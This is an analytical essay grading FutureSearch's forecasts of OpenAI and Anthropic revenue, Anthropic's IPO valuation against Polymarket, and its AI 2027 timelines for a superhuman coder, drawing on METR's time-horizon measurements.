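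FutureSearch's biggest mistake in 2025 was about sales to businesses, especially of AI agents. It expected $9 billion from enterprise plans, $5 billion from the API and $3.7 billion from agents by mid-2027, which leaves about $21 billion for consumer subscriptions. It expected most of the agent revenue to come from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for research assistants. Its median forecast included no AI software engineers. They appeared only in its optimistic case, in which agents began to replace human workers and the run rate reached $70 billion.

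The consumer part of the forecast has held up well. FutureSearch expected 62 million subscribers by mid-2027 and now counts 50 million. But it attributes the surge in the third quarter of 2026 to enterprise customers and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI told Fortune that its enterprise run rate doubled in that quarter. FutureSearch doesn't separate Codex from the rest, so it's unclear exactly how far off its agent forecast was. For comparison, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a run rate of $8 billion by May 2026, more than twice what FutureSearch had expected from all of OpenAI's agents a year later. FutureSearch had expected agents to replace workers and be priced accordingly, and it underestimated how much companies would spend on agents for their existing engineers.

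The forecast also tied OpenAI's revenue too closely to its lead over competitors. In the pessimistic case, rivals overtook OpenAI and its run rate was only $11 billion. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against about $10 billion for OpenAI, although the gap looks larger because Anthropic counts some sales before cloud companies take their share. But the market grew so fast that OpenAI still beat the median forecast.

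FutureSearch was slow to correct this. In June 2026, with another year of evidence, its median forecast for mid-2027 was $42 billion, which OpenAI passed within four months.

This forecast is separate from FutureSearch's 2025 calculation for *AI 2027*, a scenario it helped write in which AI speeds up its own development. FutureSearch worked out how the leading company could pay for that development by reaching a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2027. The calculation assumed the scenario's very capable agents would exist, so it was not a forecast of what would probably happen. In an interview that year, Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch called OpenAI's projection of $125 billion by 2029 "highly implausible in practice".

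One critic objected to the $100 billion path even granting the scenario's assumptions, because FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, when OpenAI had 20 million, and because large software contracts often take more than six months to close. The objection about contracts looks weaker now that OpenAI's enterprise run rate has doubled in three months. The current median is only $5 billion below the path, but this is poor evidence for the scenario, because $100 billion of revenue doesn't require AI that automates AI research.

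### What Anthropic would be worth

Since March 2026, FutureSearch has maintained a forecast of when Anthropic and OpenAI will go public and what each will be worth at the end of its first trading day. FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026) records the revisions. The June interval below is approximate, as quoted by the crypto exchange BitMEX in *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*.

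| Forecast made in 2026 | Median | 80% interval | Median compared with $1.28 trillion | Median compared with $1.76 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $560 billion | $320–873 billion | 56% too low | 68% too low |
| April 8 | $643 billion | $330 billion–$1.04 trillion | 50% too low | 63% too low |
| June 10 | $1.10 trillion | $750 billion–$1.7 trillion | 14% too low | 38% too low |
| October 26 | $1.81 trillion | $1.26–2.52 trillion | 41% too high | 3% too high |

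The table compares the forecasts with two results because Anthropic's shares can be counted in two ways. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on November 19 with 13.2 billion shares outstanding, which gives a market value of $1.28 trillion. The fully diluted value, about $1.76 trillion, also counts shares that don't exist yet, such as those employees can get through stock options. Compared with $1.28 trillion, the June forecast was good, and the October forecast's interval barely included the result. Compared with $1.76 trillion, the October forecast was almost perfect and the June forecast missed.

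FutureSearch had not specified in advance which share count it would use. The October question, as published, asks only for the "market capitalization". According to the reasoning below it, the choice of share count could change the answer by 5% to 10%, but the diluted value was 38% higher than the value based on shares outstanding. On November 14, five days before the listing, FutureSearch specified shares outstanding for its other valuation forecasts but did not change this one. After the listing, it graded the forecast on shares outstanding.

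This was a fair choice, and the less flattering one for FutureSearch. Market capitalization is ordinarily based on shares outstanding, and Polymarket used them in the rules for its own market on the same question, which Struct reproduces. But the October forecast had started from investors' talk of a value around $1.5 trillion and added a typical first-day gain of 10% to 20%. That talk was about the fully diluted value, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). Anthropic's offer price of $83 implied a diluted value of about $1.5 trillion, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. FutureSearch judged the investors very well but failed to say which shares it was counting. The omission is odd because the company blames most bad forecasts on badly written questions.

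Polymarket's traders could read the rule, but at one point their forecast was no better. Before Anthropic's public filing, they considered $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion the most likely range, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The direction of the revisions is more worrying than the final miss. The median more than tripled between March and August, reaching $1.82 trillion, and FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI's revenue also kept rising. Forecasters who use all their evidence should expect their next revision to average zero, so a long run of increases suggests that the early forecasts gave too little weight to continued growth. FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) said in April that its forecast was still "somewhat anchored" to companies' past growth. In FutureSearch's defense, Anthropic's run rate went from $19 billion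 to $65 billion in a few months, and a single boom like this can push every forecast the same way.

These numbers also reflect human choices. On August 29, the step that adjusts linked forecasts changed the predictions for Anthropic's listing date and first-day value, but the page's author rejected both changes. Any grade for the published forecast therefore reflects both the software's output and the author's edits.

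### Against the prediction market

FutureSearch did worse than Polymarket on timing. On October 26, the day Anthropic filed publicly, Polymarket gave an 88% chance that it would list by November 30, and FutureSearch gave about 57%. Anthropic listed on November 19, so Polymarket's Brier score was 0.014 and FutureSearch's was 0.185. In June, Polymarket had given Anthropic an 83% chance of listing before OpenAI and FutureSearch had given 63%, for Brier scores of 0.029 and 0.137. By late October, Polymarket was at 96% and FutureSearch was at 93%.

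FutureSearch's 57% forecast was roughly in line with past listings. Among 22 large US listings since 2019, half had priced their shares within 27.5 days of filing publicly, and Anthropic had 35 days until the deadline. Press reports also suggested Anthropic would list in Thanksgiving week. FutureSearch worried about a required update to the filing, falling valuations and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, none of which caused a delay. The market's probability had been 55% ten days earlier and moved much further on news of the filing.

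FutureSearch admits that the market forecast better on both questions. Both questions depended on the same listing, though, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than two. FutureSearch knew the market's prices in October and published them beside its own forecasts, so it could have matched the market's score by copying those prices.

### What is still open

| Open forecast | Median | 80% interval |
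|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's value 90 days after listing | $1.07 trillion | $680 billion–$1.7 trillion |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of May 2027 | $128 billion | $92–188 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate, mid-2027 | $95 billion | $64–145 billion |
| OpenAI's 2026 loss under standard accounting rules | $64 billion | $52–89.5 billion |
| OpenAI's first trading day | November 16, 2027 | April 2027–April 2029 |
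| OpenAI's value after its first trading day | $1.55 trillion | $670 billion–$4.25 trillion |

The forecast of Anthropic's value resolves in mid-February and has started badly. When FutureSearch last updated it, on November 26, the shares had just fallen and the company was worth about $1.09 trillion. Forlini reports that by December 4 the shares stood 45% above the offer price. With the same number of shares, that puts the company's value near $1.59 trillion, only just inside the forecast's interval.

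FutureSearch's estimate of OpenAI's loss is far above the widely cited figure of $14 billion, which excludes pay in shares and changes in the value of investors' rights. OpenAI's losses in the first half of the year were already about $34 billion, so FutureSearch is probably right that the accounting loss will be much larger than $14 billion. FutureSearch did less well on cash burn. In November it was still extrapolating from the first quarter to about $15 billion for the year, and OpenAI now projects $45 billion.

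FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI's listing date was May 2027 in March, March 2027 in June, and March 2028 in mid-October, after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. A month later, after the first part of a private funding round, FutureSearch moved the median five months earlier, even though FutureSearch (2026) had argued in October that private money would reduce the pressure to list. FutureSearch doesn't explain the change, but it may make sense because OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted.

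FutureSearch gives OpenAI a 38% chance of regaining a clear lead before it goes public, defined as releasing a model that tops most major benchmarks for four weeks in a row. FutureSearch says no model has done this since GPT-4 in early 2023. The estimate depends on how FutureSearch poses the question. Asking its software directly gave 28%, asking it to forecast the release date gave 36%, and asking it about a series of successive dates gave the 38% that FutureSearch uses.

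This choice hardly affects the valuation. In the November 14 version, OpenAI's median value 90 days after listing is $1.48 trillion with such a model and $1.25 trillion without one, so shifting the weight between them by ten percentage points changes the weighted figure by only $23 billion. FutureSearch calls the weighted figure, $1.34 trillion, the expected value, but it is an average of two medians. FutureSearch (2026) gives a 10% chance of more than $2.85 trillion if OpenAI regains the lead, and such a long upper tail would normally make the true expected value higher.

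The pace of AI research matters much more. Since November 26, FutureSearch (2026) has forecast OpenAI's first-day value by blending three cases. The median is $3.83 trillion if AI surpasses the best human scientists by mid-2027 (12% likely), $2.35 trillion if it does so in the following year (19%), and $1.30 trillion if it takes longer (69%). FutureSearch takes these probabilities from its own forecasts of AI progress.

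## Its forecasts of when AI will automate coding

FutureSearch's best-known forecast of AI progress appeared in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might become superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and wrote the story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI automates coding at a leading company in early 2027, which speeds up research so much that AI surpasses the best humans at every mental task about a year later. Most of the team expected slower progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as about an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

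FutureSearch's forecasters worked on the research behind the story but are not among its authors, as a reply to *Comments on AI 2027* points out. Besides the $100 billion revenue path, their main contribution was to *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic (2025), an appendix that lists FutureSearch as its third author. FutureSearch's press release (2025) credits the company with "five major forecasts" in AI 2027. If that means the five research appendices, it overstates the company's role. Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Dean did the appendices on computing power and security.

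People made these forecasts, not the company's software. Five forecasters took part, including Schwarz, but the appendix's headline figures combine only three forecasts, and its detailed breakdown combines only two.

The forecasts are for when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The definition requires that 5% of the company's computing power be enough to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Humans might still choose which experiments to run.

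### From a benchmark to real work

Lifland and Jurkovic designed the method, and FutureSearch adopted it. The first step is to forecast when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The tasks include making a piece of code run faster and fine-tuning a small language model. Saturation means a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human would get with eight hours per task. The top AI score in early 2025 was about 0.6, and a curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. FutureSearch and Lifland used a much wider 80% interval, from September 2025 to January 2031.

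An AI that saturates RE-Bench still works on short, tidy problems with a score to check against. The second step therefore adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. The forecasters stated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and a simulation shortened the wait as AI began to speed up research. Their median estimates were:

| Gap | FutureSearch | Lifland | Jurkovic |
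|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a human about a month | 12.7 | 18 | 16 |
| Very large codebases | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Vague goals and no automatic tests | 18.3 | 6 | 3 |
| Several connected projects | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 13.5 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Anything else | 14.7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Simple sum | 74.6 | 42.5 | 32.6 |

(The median of the total is not exactly the sum of the medians, so the last row is only a rough guide.)

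FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was January 2032, compared with December 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. All three chose later dates once they allowed for things outside the model: November 2033 for FutureSearch, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. AI 2027's charts left out FutureSearch's later date, though a table in the appendix gives the year. Every version of the model still had 2027 among the most likely single years. That can be true even with a median in 2032 because the forecasts have very long tails. FutureSearch's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

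A computational physicist who went through the code criticized its assumptions about task length. METR defines an AI's "time horizon" as the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling of this horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, whatever the starting point. When another reader started the simulation at a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026.

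This objection weakens the appendix's other method more, since that method only extrapolates the time horizon. FutureSearch entered its own figure for the task-length gap, which makes up about a sixth of its total. A more important problem is that an error in the shared code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in December 2025 that the error had shifted the model's median by about nine months. FutureSearch used the same code, so its own assumptions probably implied a date later than January 2032.

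### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch gave three reasons for its later date: research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention.

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz explained the disagreements about the bottlenecks (the gaps in the table). The biggest disagreement was over feedback. Developers train AI to code using automatic tests or ratings of its answers, but real projects often have neither. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers will need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's work, so building an AI to do the task can hardly take much less time.

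Lifland replied that an AI able to finish month-long projects would already have learned to handle many vague subtasks. But he admitted that progress on easy-to-check benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. Jurkovic found that in METR's data, AI's performance on messier tasks was 7 to 15 months behind its performance on tidier ones. He still put the gap at only three months because he expected AI to close part of it while learning to do longer tasks.

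FutureSearch's cost forecast has held up better than Lifland's. FutureSearch expected the price of a given level of AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland relied on trends of fiftyfold or more. In December 2025, Lifland found a mistake in his reasoning and said the correct method would have given about 8 or 23 months, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between the two corrected figures.

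FutureSearch's weakest large estimate is the 14.7 months for "anything else". Its explanation in the appendix repeats the one for the feedback gap word for word. This is either a copying error or a sign that FutureSearch counted one difficulty twice. In a later post, Schwarz gives a separate reason, that teams of agents must divide up the work, choose an approach and combine the results.

The second reason was that commercial incentives might lead AI companies to favor selling products over building AI for their own research. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) found some support for this. OpenAI was working on video and shopping, while xAI and Meta were building AI companions. Only Anthropic seemed focused on using coding agents to speed up its own research, and FutureSearch expected Anthropic's safety policy to slow it down.

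This argument looks weaker now, because the same product turned out to serve both goals. Anthropic sells the coding agent that its own researchers use, and its revenue overtook OpenAI's. The AI 2027 team draws the opposite conclusion from commercial success. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland's organization, AI Futures Project, added revenue to its model as a sign of how close AI is to automating coding.

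The two sides were partly answering different questions, because the shared model assumes that no government slows AI down, while FutureSearch's overall forecast allows for the possibility. The US government has since interfered a good deal. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and an export control on Anthropic's Fable model followed four months later. Neither seems to have held back Anthropic's research much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

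### Later, then earlier

For most of 2025 the other forecasters' dates moved toward FutureSearch's. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. These dates are for a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. FutureSearch took the shift as weak evidence that it had been right to expect a longer wait. It also acknowledged that if AI transformed the world in 2029 or 2032, the others' forecasts would still have been closer than its own.

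In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed course and moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. They now estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

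Schwarz moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031 the same month, in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). He was struck by how closely events had followed the AI 2027 story, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and a new model, Claude Mythos, that had gained powerful hacking abilities as a side effect of learning to code. Mythos is evidence about coding ability, but the Pentagon dispute has little bearing on when AI will automate coding. Schwarz acknowledges that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy.

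In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July the figure was about 75%, a pace at which the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In August, Lifland also compared his two original forecasts for the superhuman coder, and thought his overall date of 2030 looked better than the model's date of December 2028.

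### The November measurements

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The update calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. If nobody deliberately slows development, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the superhuman coder, in 2027. Outsiders can't check METR's assessment, the main input to the update, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

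METR's measurements of public models are easier to examine. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10% but found that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of growth at the current pace.

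These figures allow a rough update of FutureSearch's forecast. The task-length gap closes when AI can complete tasks of about 160 working hours with 80% reliability, while METR's 27 hours is for 50% reliability. METR found in 2025 that the stricter standard cuts the horizon by a factor of five, which leaves about 5.4 hours. Reaching 160 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 18 months, so this gap would close in spring 2028. FutureSearch's other gaps add up to 62 months at the 2024 pace. If progress continues at twice the historical rate, they will take 31 months, and the superhuman coder will arrive around the end of 2030. With Lifland's smaller gaps, it will arrive in spring 2029. Both dates will be too late if research keeps accelerating or if AI has already closed part of the other gaps.

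Schwarz's forecast of 2031 is therefore still defensible if FutureSearch was right about the size of the gaps. Some evidence suggests it was right about feedback. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

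FutureSearch's median of 2031 for a superhuman coder is probably out of date, because its own recent forecasts suggest an earlier one. The forecasts behind its November valuation of OpenAI imply a 31% chance that AI surpasses the best human scientists by mid-2028. An AI that good could presumably also do the coding, so a superhuman coder should be at least as likely by then. A 2031 median would then add at most 19 percentage points over the next two and a half years or more, which is hard to believe for an easier milestone.

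FutureSearch is still far more cautious than the AI 2027 team. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

### Superintelligence in 2031?

According to The Transcript Desk, Schwarz said in summer 2026 that his forecast from the AI 2027 work, of "something that looks like superintelligence around 2031", was "roughly stable". In April he had given the same year for the superhuman coder. Both forecasts can be right if the coder arrives early in 2031 and superintelligence follows within months, though even AI 2027, a deliberately fast scenario, puts about a year between them. The obstacles that FutureSearch expects before the coder should also slow progress after it.

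Schwarz's word "stable" is also hard to reconcile with the earlier forecasts. The AI 2027 work had forecast a superhuman coder in 2032 or 2033, so a stable forecast for superintelligence would be later than that. Schwarz was speaking off the cuff and may have been using one date for the whole transition, as FutureSearch does when it treats the superhuman coder as a proxy for human-level AI in general.

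### Events without precedent

Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but superhuman coders have no precedent. Neither does a verified US-China treaty to slow down AI, which FutureSearch's software gave a 1% chance. That forecast gave Alexander an "uh oh" moment, because his movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided, however, that the question was too unlike the ones AI forecasters have a good record on. He added in Astral Codex Ten that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted AI better than superforecasters have. He conceded that it looked bad to reject the software the first time its forecast seriously conflicted with his worldview.

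His claim about experts has support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts underestimated it less. But the treaty depends at least as much on diplomacy as on AI, and nobody can infer from the speed of AI progress whether two rival governments will open their data centers to inspection. Todd's result is a better reason to distrust FutureSearch's late date for the superhuman coder than its 1% forecast for the treaty.

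A top human forecaster made a broader version of Alexander's argument to Schwarz. He expects FutureSearch's system to beat him in a tournament about ordinary near-term events, but he thinks he would have a huge edge in a world transformed by AI, because AI learns from past events and forecasting in unfamiliar conditions takes lateral thinking. Schwarz replies that AI is improving so fast that it will master this too, and that people aren't particularly good at imagining such a world either.

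Pastcasting can't settle the matter because its questions come from the recent past. Schwarz expects some evidence to accumulate as AI makes the news stranger and forecasting sites write questions about it. He expects "the wild west" if the change is abrupt.
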